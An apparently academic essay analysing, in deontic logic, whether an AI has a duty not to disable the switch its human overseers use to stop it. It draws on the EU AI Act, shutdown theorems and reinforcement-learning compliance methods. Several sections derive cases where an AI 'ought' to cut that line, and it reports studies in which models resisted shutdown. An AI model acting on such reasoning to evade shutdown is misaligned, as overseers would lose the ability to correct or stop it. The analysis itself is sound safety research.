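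◇[H]X(DUTY ∧ ◇[H]X¬DUTY)

This gives H a chance to reconsider, but a revocation still comes too late if H makes it at the moment when the duty has lapsed.

◇[H]X¬DUTY combines the legal effect of signing with the physical ability to sign. For legal effect alone, Rong and Ding suggest a conditional, here □G′([H]*sign* → X¬DUTY). Under this formula, the duty lapses at the next moment whenever H signs, but H may be unable to sign. The same distinction applies to the more important power to put the AI back under its duty. Overseers who are locked out of the system where they would sign still have that legal power but cannot use it.

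### The EU AI Act and Microsoft's draft code

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. As Lawniczak notes, it mostly expresses obligations with "shall" and prohibitions with "shall not". Article 14, on human oversight, is close to O KEEP in content. It requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, this includes enabling overseers to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

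But the Act places the duty on providers, the companies that develop AI systems or have them developed, not on the AI. AI systems are the grammatical subject of Article 8, which requires high-risk systems to comply with the Act's requirements, but Lawniczak reads this kind of sentence as a statement of what ought to be the case. Article 16 requires providers to ensure that the systems comply. Lawniczak's encoding of parts of the Act also treats an AI system as an object with properties, such as being high-risk, and not as an agent that makes choices.

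Let P be a provider who chooses a design at the moment before m1, and let O_P be its obligation operator. A strict version of the oversight rule is then O_P XKEEP. This demands more than O KEEP does, as a short derivation shows:

1. Suppose P's choice guarantees XKEEP. Then KEEP is true at the next moment on every history in that choice.
2. No agent can choose between histories that still share their next moment. So P's choice contains every history through whichever moment comes next.
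3. KEEP is therefore settled at that moment, and the AI has no choice there that guarantees LOSS.

In symbols:

[P]XKEEP → X¬◇[AI dstit]LOSS

The strict duty requires a provider to build an AI that is unable to take the switch away, and to make sure that the line cannot fail through neglect. An AI that could cut the line but has learned not to would not fulfil the duty, however reliable it was. The Act is less strict than this formula, because "effectively", "appropriate" and "proportionate" are matters of degree. Lawniczak lists such vagueness among the features that make the Act hard to formalise.

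Article 20 of the Act also requires a provider with reason to consider that its system does not conform to the Act to immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. Lawniczak classifies this as a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that arises only when somebody has violated another obligation. An AI that has made itself impossible to stop would also obstruct this remedy, since its provider might no longer be able to disable it.

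An obligation on the provider does not entail one on the AI. If a provider ships a system that can cut the line, O_P XKEEP is compatible with any marking of the AI's own choices. A code of conduct for the models themselves could fill this gap. Microsoft AI published a draft of such a code, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, in September 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters that it was a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that it runs to 37 pages, is meant to guide model development from 2027, and aims to ensure that humans retain meaningful control. It also bans certain actions, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control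 over AI development*.

The aim of retaining control resembles O KEEP, while a ban on particular actions resembles the plain prohibition or O¬*neglect*. THE Journal, in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), reports that models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

A duty to accept shutdown can mean two things. It may forbid the AI to tamper with the switch beforehand, which is the plain prohibition again. Or it may require the AI to halt when told to. Let *press* mean that H presses the button and *halt* that the AI halts itself. The second requirement then has the form of a Hohfeldian power:

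□G′([H]*press* → XO*halt*)

Whenever H presses the button, the AI ought to halt at the next moment. H therefore has the power to create a duty, but this does not guarantee that the AI will halt. As long as the AI can choose to keep running, H lacks the ability to stop it, ◇[H]*stop*. A switch that cuts the electricity gives H that ability, even if the AI is disobedient. When there is a working switch to protect, a code that relies on obedience alone therefore protects people less than the prohibition on taking away human abilities does.

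The requirement to fail a task rather than work around the rules fits the view that the obligation is only a constraint, because on this view a forbidden choice stays forbidden however valuable the task is. But THE Journal also reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Dividing choices into permitted and forbidden does not compare things by importance in this way.

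That division also doesn't protect against a bad rule-maker. A marking that permits only cutting the line meets all of Rong and Ding's conditions and makes O LOSS true, which means that the AI ought to take the ability away. Rong and Ding acknowledge that they don't explain why some actions are allowed and others forbidden. To argue that such a marking is wrong, one has to appeal to something other than the marking, such as the value of the outcomes of the AI's choices.

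## The view that the obligation follows from the value of outcomes

If a company marks cutting the line as the AI's only permitted choice, the obvious objection is that this leads to worse outcomes. Horty's theory addresses this objection by deriving the permitted choices from the values of the histories they leave open. Whether the AI ought to leave the stop switch alone then depends on those values, and with some ordinary values it ought to disable the switch.

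### From values to oughts

Horty gives every history a numerical value. On the simplest theory of obligation based on these values, whatever is true on all the best histories through the present moment ought to be the case, and an agent ought to do whatever it ought to be the case that the agent does. Horty rejects the second claim, using the example of a gambler who can stake $5 on a bet or keep the money. She ends up with $10 if she bets and wins, and with nothing if she bets and loses. On the best history she bets and wins, so the simple theory implies that she ought to bet, whatever the odds, even though she cannot choose whether she wins.

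Paul Bartha, reviewing Horty's book, found a flaw in the example. If everyone counts equally toward an outcome's value, we have to include the bookmaker's money, and then all the outcomes are equally good. He suggested replacing the bet with a decision about whether to allow research that could bring either cheap energy or a nuclear disaster.

One could repair the simple theory by weighting values with probabilities. Horty avoids this because he thinks that probabilities of outcomes, especially outcomes that depend on what agents choose, are often unavailable or meaningless. He compares choices by dominance instead. In the form that *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* gives them, the definitions are:

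- For sets of histories X and Y, X ≤ Y if every history in Y is worth at least as much as every history in X.
- A state S is one combination of the choices that the other agents have at the same moment.
- For two choices K and K′ of the AI, K ≤ K′ if K ∩ S ≤ K′ ∩ S in every state S.
- K′ dominates K if K ≤ K′ but not K′ ≤ K. A choice is undominated if no other choice of the same agent dominates it.
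- ⊙[AI]φ, the dominance ought, is true if every undominated choice of the AI guarantees φ.

The operator ⊙ is O with the undominated choices marked as permitted. Comparing choices state by state lets us rank some that we couldn't rank by comparing their whole sets of outcomes. Suppose one choice yields 1 or 5 and another yields 2 or 6, depending on what somebody else does. The second choice is better in each state, but the whole sets are incomparable because 5 is more than 2. Betting gives the gambler {0, 10} and keeping the money gives her {5}. Neither choice dominates, so she has no duty either way, which seems right.

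### A task that is certainly good

In the switch model, the AI can keep the line to the stop switch or cut it, and H can stop the AI at the next moment only if it keeps the line. Let the AI's task be worth 10 if it runs and 0 if H stops it. Then k1, where H presses, is worth 0, and k2 and c are each worth 10. H has only one choice at m1, so there is only one state to consider. Keeping the line gives {0, 10} and cutting it gives {10}. Cutting dominates, so ⊙[AI]LOSS is true, which means the AI ought to make sure that people cannot stop it.

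As long as k1 is in the tree, keeping the line can turn out worse than cutting it and can never turn out better, however unlikely H is to press. This is because we assumed that stopping the task is always a mistake, which makes the switch useless.

Horty's values rank histories for all the agents together, so the 10 is not the AI's private reward. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen explain in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) that the values could stand for total utility, average utility or something that takes account of distribution. Bartha objected that a single ranking for everyone is a utilitarian assumption, which leaves no room for conflicts between one agent's interest and the common good. The assumption is harmless for cars that share the goal of avoiding a collision, but less so for an AI whose overseers want to stop it, because the AI and its overseers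 may disagree about the ranking. If the designers use the AI's reward for finishing tasks as the value of a history, ⊙ identifies what would maximise that reward, and they have no reason to call this an obligation.

### A task that may be harmful

Now suppose that the task may be harmful, in which case it is worth −100 if it runs. We can treat nature as a third agent whose choice at m1 settles which kind of task it is:

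| | Task is good | Task is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps the line, H presses | 0 | 0 |
| AI keeps the line, H waits | 10 | −100 |
| AI cuts the line | 10 | −100 |

If the task is good, cutting is the better choice, as before. If the task is harmful, keeping gives {0, −100} and cutting gives {−100}, so keeping is better. Neither choice dominates the other, so ⊙[AI]φ is true only if φ is settled anyway. The AI therefore has no duty to cut the line or to keep it, and even the plain prohibition on guaranteeing the loss is false. Replacing −100 with minus a billion would not change this, because dominance depends only on which outcomes are better, not by how much.

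Dominance counts every history in the tree, including those on which the overseers get it wrong, even if they have so far stopped every harmful task and never a good one. Removing the history on which H presses during a good task would leave H with only one choice during a good task, which is to wait. ◇[H]*stop* would then be false there, and the AI would no longer guarantee KEEP by leaving the line alone. H can use an ability to stop the AI at the wrong time as well as at the right time, so we cannot remove the misuse without removing the ability.

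Paul McNamara made a similar objection to Horty's theory in general. Suppose someone has a duty to keep an appointment and can get there only by driving. At any crossing another driver could run a red light and kill her, so driving does not dominate staying at home, and she has no duty based on dominance to keep the appointment. He concluded that there would be "far too few dominance oughts". He thinks that in ordinary life we rely on something more than dominance, or on something else altogether, although we usually have no numerical probabilities.

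The logic has a way to assume reliability without deleting anything. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* includes Horty's conditional ought, which compares choices while ignoring the histories that violate a condition. Let the condition be that H makes no mistake with a working switch. In the remaining histories, keeping the line has value 10 or 0 and cutting it has value 10 or −100, so keeping dominates, and under this condition the AI ought to guarantee KEEP. But the condition isn't settled at m1, so the AI's obligation is conditional on the overseers doing well, and an AI inclined to cut the line would dispute that they will.

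### Giving the ability a value of its own

So far k2 and c have had the same value whenever the task is the same. They differ only in whether H could have stopped the AI, which we have given no weight. Suppose people value the ability itself, perhaps because they do not want to live at the mercy of even a benevolent machine. We then add b to the value of every history on which KEEP is true.

If the task is good, keeping the line now gives {b, b + 10} and cutting it gives 10, so keeping is at least as good if b is at least 10. If the task is harmful, any positive b is enough. Keeping therefore dominates if b is at least 10, meaning that the ability is worth at least as much as the whole task. In that case, both ⊙[AI]KEEP and the plain prohibition are true.

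This assumes that nature settles at m1 whether the task is harmful. If later events settle it, such as what a customer does with the results, there is no state to hold constant, so we have to compare keeping as a whole, {b, b + 10, b − 100}, with cutting as a whole, {10, −100}. Keeping then dominates only if b − 100 is at least 10, which means b must be at least 110. It is hard to see why the timing should matter so much when the AI knows the same amount about the task in both cases.

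Dominance also permits neglect. Suppose that the task is certainly good, that b is 20, and that the AI can also neglect the line, which may then hold or fail. Keeping gives {20, 30}, neglecting gives {10, 20, 30} and cutting gives {10}. Keeping and neglecting both dominate cutting, so the plain prohibition is true. But keeping does not dominate neglecting, because a neglected line that holds gives 30 if H waits, while keeping the line gives only 20 if H presses. Raising b raises both figures equally, so ⊙[AI]KEEP stays false however much people value the ability. This happens because, as McNamara noticed, a set of histories in Horty's ordering is at least as good as itself only if all its histories have the same value.

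### Expected value

Most of these difficulties disappear if we do what Horty declined to do and use probabilities. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the task is good, and that H makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever kind of task it is. We can leave out b. The expected values are:

- Keeping: 0.95 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.05 × 100 × e = 9.5 − 14.5e
- Cutting: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

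Keeping the line is better than cutting it if e, the overseers' error rate, is below about 0.345, so the AI ought to leave them the switch even if they are wrong a third of the time. The obligation now depends on how reliable the overseers are and how large the harm is. If maintaining the line has no downside, neglecting it is also worse than keeping it, because neglect only adds a chance of the same outcome as cutting.

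However, the result is sensitive to how probable it is that the task is good:

| Probability that the task is good | Keeping is better if H errs in fewer than |
|---|---|
| 90% | 53% of cases |
| 95% | 34% of cases |
| 99% | 9% of cases |
| 99.9% | 1% of cases |

If overseers err in 2% of cases and an AI is 99.9% sure of its task, then by the AI's own probabilities it ought to cut the line to the switch. An overconfident AI would therefore have no duty to leave the line intact just when people most need the switch.

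### Whose probabilities?

STIT logicians have studied how ignorance affects what an agent ought to do. In *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019) discuss three of Horty's puzzles about a hidden coin. In one of them, a person can bet on heads, bet on tails or decline to bet. A correct bet wins €10, a wrong one wins nothing, and declining earns €5. Whichever side of the coin is up, betting on that side dominates the other options. The person therefore ought to gamble, and knows this, although they may well win nothing.

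Ramírez Abarca and Broersen therefore distinguish what an agent objectively ought to do from what it subjectively ought to do. For the subjective ought, one choice is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good at every moment the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. In the coin puzzle, the agent then has no duty to gamble. If declining also wins €10, the agent has a duty to decline, which again seems right.

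Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's later logic adds an ought based on the agent's beliefs and on expected value. Their example is inspired by the film *The Verdict*. A patient needs surgery, and the anaesthetic is deadly to anyone who has eaten recently. The patient's chart wrongly suggests an empty stomach. The doctor gives the anaesthetic, and the patient dies. In their model, success is worth 1, withholding the anaesthetic 0 and death −1, and the doctor thinks an empty stomach is nine times as likely as a full one. The doctor objectively ought to withhold the anaesthetic, but has no subjective duty to give or withhold it. Under the belief-based ought, the doctor has a duty to give it, and they regard this as a good reason to excuse the doctor.

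The AI is in the same position if its task was already good or harmful before m1 and it does not know which. When b is zero, it objectively ought to cut the line if the task is good and keep it if the task is harmful. Subjectively, it has no obligation to do either until b reaches 10. Based on its beliefs, it ought to choose the action with the higher expected value, calculated with its own probabilities.

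Ramírez Abarca and Broersen give this logic a sound, complete and decidable axiom system. An agent always knows what it ought to do in the belief-based sense and is able to do it knowingly, so the operator is suitable for guiding a choice and for deciding whom to blame. It is weaker as a safeguard, because somebody who gives the AI a false chart can give it a duty to cut the line, and the AI then has the same excuse as the doctor.

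### Thornley's shutdown theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved theorems about when an agent with preferences will interfere with its own shutdown button. They concern what the agent will do, but they use much the same elements as the calculation above. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the setting of the first theorem, in which an agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Thornley assumes that the agent looks at least one step ahead, has transitive preferences, prefers better chances of better outcomes and meets some similar conditions. If such an agent prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects with one, it will reliably try to prevent the press, and if it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause one.

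The switch model gives the same result if H presses with the same probability g whether the task is good or harmful. Keeping is then worth 4.5 × (1 − g), which is less than 4.5 for every positive g, so the AI prefers to cut. The earlier calculation gave a different result because reliable overseers mostly press when the task is harmful. Thornley's setting excludes this because the agent's action there changes only the chance of a press, not what is likely to follow if nobody presses.

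Thorstad's reply to the theorem relies on the same point. His dog would rather eat something it has found in the street than not eat it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent may prefer to go on running, yet prefer to shut down when asked. One reason is that a request to shut down is evidence of danger. If H errs in 10% of cases, a press raises the probability that the task is harmful from 5% to about 32%, and the expected value of running falls to about −25. The agent may also care about respecting people's requests. Thorstad concludes that the theorem supports fears of catastrophe only with further assumptions, for instance that the agent will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned about them.

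His first reason does not protect the switch when people need it, which is when the AI would not obey a request to stop. With our numbers, the AI does better by keeping the line exactly when H errs in fewer than 34.5% of cases. This is also exactly when the AI, on learning that H wants to press, would expect more value from stopping than from running. So an AI that follows its own estimates leaves people the switch only if it would obey a request to stop anyway.

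Experiments on AI models show both reactions. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Much as in our case of the task that is certainly good, they had orders to finish a task and no reason to think stopping would do any good. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when given the reason for the shutdown, that a more capable system would replace them.

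The value b corresponds to breaking one of Thornley's conditions, which is that an agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button. Thornley doubts that training an AI to dislike such manipulation would make it safe. The dislike might cover only the kinds of manipulation that came up in training, or be too weak if the AI later finds an unusually valuable opportunity. The dominance calculation illustrates the second worry, since a task worth 1,000 requires b to be at least 1,000.

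One response is to use non-Archimedean utilities, under which no amount of task value can outweigh the ability. Microsoft's draft code similarly ranks human control above finishing a task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a person, and requires that blocking a shutdown the person wants is always a dominated choice. In the switch model, if histories are ranked by KEEP first and by the task only to break ties, keeping dominates cutting, whatever the task is worth. But such a ranking is too strict when combined with probabilities. If guarding the line all night reduced the risk of failure from two in a million to one in a million, the AI would have to guard it every night and never start the job.

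Thornley's other two theorems show why indifference is difficult to achieve. If an agent can compare all outcomes and its preferences are transitive, then improving one of two outcomes it values equally makes it prefer the improved one. For example, an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short or a long life can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short life with a long one. A patient agent will also make sacrifices to get the outcome it prefers. If it prefers 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today, it may give up the 50 to avoid a shutdown.

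Horty's ordering of choices is incomplete, so it does not meet the second theorem's assumption. Thornley hopes that incomplete preferences will keep agents from resisting shutdown. Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues built on this idea by training agents in small grid worlds to have preferences only between histories of the same length. The agents learned to randomise between short and long histories. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful. If a button extends a game from two steps to five, they do not favour the longer game, however many coins it offers. Incomplete preferences are also a problem for the rule about AI, because an agent with no preference between shutdown and survival has no duty either to cut the line or to leave it alone.

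### Vehicles and learning agents

Engineers have used the value-based logics to check the obligations of machines. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) translated part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Intel's proposed rules for self-driving cars, into Horty's dominance logic and found that the rules allow a car to facilitate an accident. They also wrote the first program that checks whether a model of a system has a given dominance obligation, and ran it on a highway driving controller.

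For machines that learn from rewards, they moved to expected value. The usual model of such a machine is a Markov decision process: in each state the agent picks an action, chance determines the next state, and each state brings a reward. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turn this into a STIT model by unrolling it into a tree. Every visit to a state becomes a moment, every action becomes a choice, and the value of a history is its sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The quality Q of a choice K at moment m is:

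Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′|m) × max Q(K′)

The sum runs over the moments m′ that may follow K, and the maximum is over the agent's choices K′ at m′. The agent ought to see to φ if every choice with the highest Q guarantees φ. These are the optimal choices in standard reinforcement learning theory. A strategic version of the ought concerns what follows if the agent acts optimally from now on. To check it, their program computes the best policy, removes all other actions and tests whether φ holds. On a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and over three million transitions, this took about 20 to 25 seconds per formula.

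In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's main example, a drone carries hazardous material to a hospital in high wind. It gets 10 points for being at the hospital and loses 1 point everywhere else. The quickest route crosses a playground, which they want the drone to avoid with a probability of at least 0.75. The policy with the highest reward scores 142 but almost always crosses the playground. They adjusted the policy step by step, improving its chance of avoiding the playground whenever that was below 0.75 and its reward otherwise. The resulting policy avoided the playground with a probability close to 0.75 and scored almost 120.

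Another of their experiments bears on the difference between having a duty not to do something and being unable to do it. In random grid worlds, they put a "shield" on the agent that blocked every forbidden action during learning. The agent never broke the rule, but it did not learn to follow it. Without the shield, the probability that its policy would comply fell below 0.2 on average. Similarly, an AI that trains with a line it cannot cut may not learn to leave lines alone.

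The translation has a serious gap for our purposes, because the model can represent how often people stop the AI but not whether they could. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, note that it treats all other agents as part of the chance and indeterminacy of the environment. H is then no longer an agent with choices, so ◇[H]*stop* cannot appear in a formula. A designer can work around this by labelling the states in which the line is intact and requiring that it stay intact with a probability of, say, 0.99. Unlike O KEEP, this requirement can be met even though a well-kept line may fail once in a million nights. But the designer has to decide in advance what counts as being able to stop the AI.

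The definition of the ought gives an agent only the duties that its best policy fulfils. The drone's best policy takes it across the playground, so its delivery reward gives it no duty to stay away, but Shea-Blymyer and Abbas impose that duty anyway.

Makarova and Abbas distinguish the reward for the agent's mission from a second, implicit reward that would make compliance optimal. Their method can be used without knowing the second reward. It starts with a policy that satisfies the rule. In each state, it considers only actions that keep the probability of compliance high enough, and picks the one that is best for the mission. They prove that, without random exploration, the method ends in a compliant policy that no single change of action can improve while still obeying the rule, though this policy may not be the best overall. In a robot example with six states, the method stopped at a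 worse policy. Even with the most helpful amount of random exploration, it found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs on the harder of two rules.

For some rules, it may be impossible to specify the second, implicit reward state by state, and then one has to assign values to whole histories. But Makarova and Abbas observe that deciding which histories deserve a high value requires a logical statement of what makes a history good, and the rule was already such a statement. They acknowledge that this circularity seems to make the second reward superfluous, which would contradict the basic premise of STIT logics that obligations derive from utilities.

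### The utilitarian's reply

A utilitarian can accept all of this and still ask how the alternative explains the AI's duty. If the prohibition on cutting the line doesn't depend on any difference in the value of outcomes, why does the AI have a duty not to cut the line rather than a duty to cut it?

The utilitarian needs values that we can defend without mentioning the rule, because at any one moment some assignment of values fits any marking of choices as permitted or forbidden. If we give 1 to all histories in permitted choices and 0 to the rest, the permitted choices are exactly the undominated ones, even when the marking permits only cutting. The good that people do by stopping harmful tasks is a value we can defend independently, but the expected values already include it, and it does not always favour the switch. The value b may be another, since people do seem to mind being at the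 mercy of others, even others who treat them well. But if we choose b just large enough to make cutting wrong, it can't explain the prohibition, because we used the prohibition to choose it.

A better reply is to apply the values to rules instead of single choices, as in the rule utilitarianism that Horty also models in his book. Suppose that tasks are good 95% of the time but the AI believes the figure is 99.9%, and that overseers err in 2% of cases. If the AI acts on its own estimates, it cuts the line, and the true expected value is 4.5. If it follows a rule never to cut, the expected value is about 9.2. This difference gives the designers a reason to mark cutting as forbidden and to keep the AI from recalculating. On this account the duty is based on the value of outcomes, but the AI cannot discover the duty from its own estimates.

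## The view that the obligation is a duty to refrain

The value-based view and the view of the rule as a bare constraint disagree about why cutting the line is wrong, but they can agree on the formula for the AI's duty, O¬[AI dstit]LOSS. In this formula, O applies to a mere negation, which Belnap and Perloff do not accept as the content of a duty. If they are right, the prohibition has to be a duty to do something, namely to refrain.

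### "Never sell him"

According to Belnap and Perloff's restricted complement thesis, only agentive sentences can be the content of an order, an obligation, a prohibition or a permission. A sentence is agentive for an agent if it is equivalent to saying that the agent sees to it that the sentence is true. When Madame Bonacieux writes to d'Artagnan "Be in Saint-Cloud at ten o'clock", the words describe his whereabouts, but she is ordering him to see to it that he is there. On their reading, when d'Artagnan's father says of an old yellow horse "Never sell him", he is telling his son to see to it that his son does not see to the sale, although he seems to demand only that his son not sell the horse.

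Belnap argues that a negated action usually isn't an action. For example, you did not see to it that the moon hung high last night, but you also did not see to it that you failed to do so. Belnap therefore calls it an "ill-formed question" whether being forbidden to do something is the same as being obligated not to do it.

One might instead equate a prohibition on seeing to Q with an obligation to see to ¬Q. Belnap and Perloff reject this as generally false. In our case it would turn the prohibition on guaranteeing LOSS into a duty to guarantee KEEP, which also rules out neglecting the line. Their own proposal, which they call a conjecture, is:

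Forbidden: [α stit: Q] ↔ Obligated: [α stit: ¬[α stit: Q]]

They think that the ideas in their paper work equally well for the achievement stit and the deliberative one. With the deliberative operator, the rule about AI becomes:

O[AI dstit]¬[AI dstit]LOSS

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Complements* reports McNamara's objection to the restricted complement thesis, which is that we are sometimes obligated to be a certain way, such as in our office. He also finds it plausible that a duty to act is itself a duty to be a certain way, namely to be the agent of some state of affairs. A related dispute concerns the word "ought". Skibra (2022), in *Ought and agency*, contrasts "There ought not be childhood death and disease" with "You ought to keep that promise", and discusses a theory on which the difference is whether the content of the ought includes agency. We can test the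 duty to refrain without settling these disputes, by working out what the formula requires of an AI.

### Not doing and refraining

With the Chellas operator, seeing to it that one does not see to something is the same as not seeing to it:

¬[AI]φ ↔ [AI]¬[AI]φ

1. Suppose [AI]φ is false on a history h, and let K be the AI's choice on h. Then φ is false on at least one history in K.
2. [AI]φ is true on a history only if φ is true throughout the choice that contains it. So [AI]φ is false on every history in K.
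3. The AI's choice therefore guarantees ¬[AI]φ, which means that [AI]¬[AI]φ is true on h.
4. Conversely, whatever the AI guarantees is true, so [AI]¬[AI]φ implies ¬[AI]φ.

It follows that O¬[AI]LOSS and O[AI]¬[AI]LOSS are equivalent. The same steps show that ¬[AI dstit]LOSS is equivalent to [AI]¬[AI dstit]LOSS, because [AI dstit]LOSS also has the same truth value throughout a choice. So if "sees to it" can have the Chellas sense, the plain prohibition already meets the restricted complement thesis. But in that sense, you also saw to it last night that you did not hang the moon. The course notes from Ruhr University Bochum conclude that the Chellas operator cannot express refraining as something an agent actively does.

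With the deliberative operator, the formula for refraining is equivalent to not doing something while being able to do it:

[AI dstit]¬[AI dstit]φ ↔ (¬[AI dstit]φ ∧ ◇[AI dstit]φ)

1. Suppose the left side is true on h. What an agent sees to is true, so ¬[AI dstit]φ is true on h. The deliberative operator also requires that ¬[AI dstit]φ be false on some history through the moment. On that history [AI dstit]φ is true, so ◇[AI dstit]φ is true.
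2. Suppose the right side is true on h, and let K be the AI's choice on h. [AI dstit]φ is false on h and therefore throughout K, so the AI's choice guarantees ¬[AI dstit]φ. Since [AI dstit]φ is true on some other history, ¬[AI dstit]φ was not settled. Both parts of the truth condition hold.

The right side goes back to the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. In "Act and Ability", a chapter of his 1963 book *Norm and Action*, he wrote that forbearing is "not the same as not-doing simpliciter". Ramírez Abarca gives the example that he is not flying to the moon right now, but he isn't refraining from it either, because he can't.

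Von Wright also set out when an act is possible. Nobody can open a door that is already open, or one that a spring is about to pull open anyway. The deliberative operator similarly rules out seeing to what is already settled. If a storm is certain to break the line before the next moment, LOSS is settled. The AI then cannot see to the loss, so it cannot refrain from seeing to it either.

Refraining from seeing to a loss is also different from preventing it. In the version of the switch model where the AI can keep, cut or neglect the line, a neglected line may hold or fail. An AI that keeps the line both refrains from seeing to the loss and prevents it. An AI that neglects the line also refrains, but it doesn't prevent the loss, which still happens if the line fails.

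### Refraining from refraining

With the deliberative operator, an AI refrains from refraining from φ exactly when it sees to φ. To refrain from refraining, the AI must be able to refrain but not do so. If it is not refraining from φ, then either it sees to φ or it is unable to. Being able to refrain requires being able to see to φ, so the AI must be seeing to φ. Conversely, if the AI sees to φ, then φ is false on some history through the moment. The AI would have refrained on that history, so by seeing to φ it refrains from refraining.

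For Belnap and Perloff's achievement stit, which traces a present fact to an earlier choice, doing is equivalent to refraining from refraining only if there are no "busy choosers". A busy chooser makes infinitely many real choices in a finite time. Belnap's example is a runner who finishes a mile in exactly ten minutes and could have dropped out at infinitely many moments, with no last opportunity before the finish. Without busy choosers, he says, you cannot refrain from refraining from juggling sixteen balls unless you juggle them. *Doing and refraining from refraining* (1994) shows that in every structure that contains a busy chooser, neither doing nor refraining from refraining implies the other. Our models have no busy choosers, because the operator X assumes that time moves in steps. Only finitely many moments lie between any two, so an agent cannot make infinitely many choices between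 them.

This equivalence supports the other half of Belnap and Perloff's conjecture, that an obligation to see to Q is a prohibition on refraining from seeing to Q. If the AI can guarantee KEEP, we can express its duty to do so as a ban on refraining from it, which rules out both cutting and neglecting the line. So whether a prohibition is lenient about neglect depends on whether it forbids the AI to see to LOSS or to refrain from seeing to KEEP.

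### Three AIs

To compare the plain prohibition with the duty to refrain, we use the original switch model, where keeping the line is the only permitted choice. One AI can cut the line but leaves it alone, so the history is k1 or k2, while another can cut it and does, so the history is c. For a third AI, which cannot cut the line, we delete c from the model. Müller writes in *On the Formal Structure of Continuous Action* that an agent with only one option has no choice at that moment.

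| | Plain prohibition, O¬[AI dstit]LOSS | Duty to refrain, O[AI dstit]¬[AI dstit]LOSS |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cut the line and leaves it alone | The AI obeys | The AI obeys |
| AI can cut the line and does | The AI violates it | The AI violates it |
| AI has no way to cut the line | The AI obeys emptily | The AI has no such duty |

The two formulas differ only for the AI that has no way to cut the line. This AI does not guarantee LOSS on either of its two histories, k1 and k2, so the plain prohibition is true and the AI cannot violate it. But refraining requires some history on which the AI does guarantee LOSS. Because there is none, the AI refrains on neither history, and the duty to refrain is false. Giving this AI the option of neglecting the line would not change the result, because neglect does not guarantee LOSS.

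An AI that has the password to the line but has been trained so thoroughly that it will certainly never use it is harder to classify. If "certainly" means that no history through m1 contains a cut, the model treats this AI exactly like one without the password. Under Müller's assumption that agency requires an open future, it has no duty to refrain. Overseers would have good reason to resist this classification, since they may be wrong about what the training achieved.

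Müller's own logic suggests a better way to represent such an AI. To describe actions in progress, such as peeling an apple, he adds a strategy that gives the agent a default for each later choice. The agent can still depart from the default, for example by stopping halfway through the apple. If we treat training as such a default and let the AI's access determine which choices it has, the AI with the password can cut the line, so it refrains each time it leaves the line alone.

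### What the duty presupposes

The comparison of the three AIs reflects a general equivalence:

O[AI dstit]¬[AI dstit]LOSS ↔ (O¬[AI dstit]LOSS ∧ ◇[AI dstit]LOSS)

The duty to refrain is equivalent to the plain prohibition plus the claim that the AI has the power to disable the switch. Refraining is equivalent to not doing something while being able to do it, and an obligation to φ and ψ is an obligation to each, so the duty makes both the not-doing and the ability obligatory. Whether the AI is able to guarantee the loss does not vary between histories through the same moment, so the ability is "obligatory" exactly when the AI has it.

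In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing*, McNamara leaves open whether the difference between not doing something and refraining from it matters much for the theory of obligation. The difference does not affect which choices an AI may make under the rule against taking away human abilities. When the AI has the power to take them away, the formulas for a duty not to do so and a duty to refrain are true under exactly the same classifications of its choices as permitted or forbidden. An AI without that power has no forbidden act to choose.

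But the extra claim does say something about the people. Because ◇[H]KEEP rules out ◇[AI]LOSS, the duty implies that they cannot secure their next ability by themselves:

O[AI dstit]¬[AI dstit]LOSS → ¬◇[H]KEEP

A company that says its AI has a duty to refrain from disabling the switch thereby admits that the overseers depend on the AI's restraint.

The conjecture also causes trouble for permission. Belnap and Perloff keep the standard principle that an act is forbidden exactly when it is not permitted. The AI that cannot cut the line has no duty to refrain, so according to the conjecture it is not forbidden to guarantee the loss. By the standard principle, it is therefore permitted to do so. Von Wright noticed a similar oddity in the Gifford Archives' *Norms and Existence*, a later chapter of the same book. He wrote that if permission is only the absence of a prohibition, an agent has permission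 to do anything that it cannot do.

He decided that permission, like obligation, should presuppose ability. With the deliberative operator, one cannot then hold both the conjecture and the standard principle. It seems best to restrict the conjecture. On the view that obligations select among an agent's choices, the AI may guarantee the loss only if it has a choice that does so and that choice is permitted. "Forbidden" then means the plain prohibition, and an agent that could do otherwise obeys it by refraining.

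### A duty that lapses and a goal of refraining

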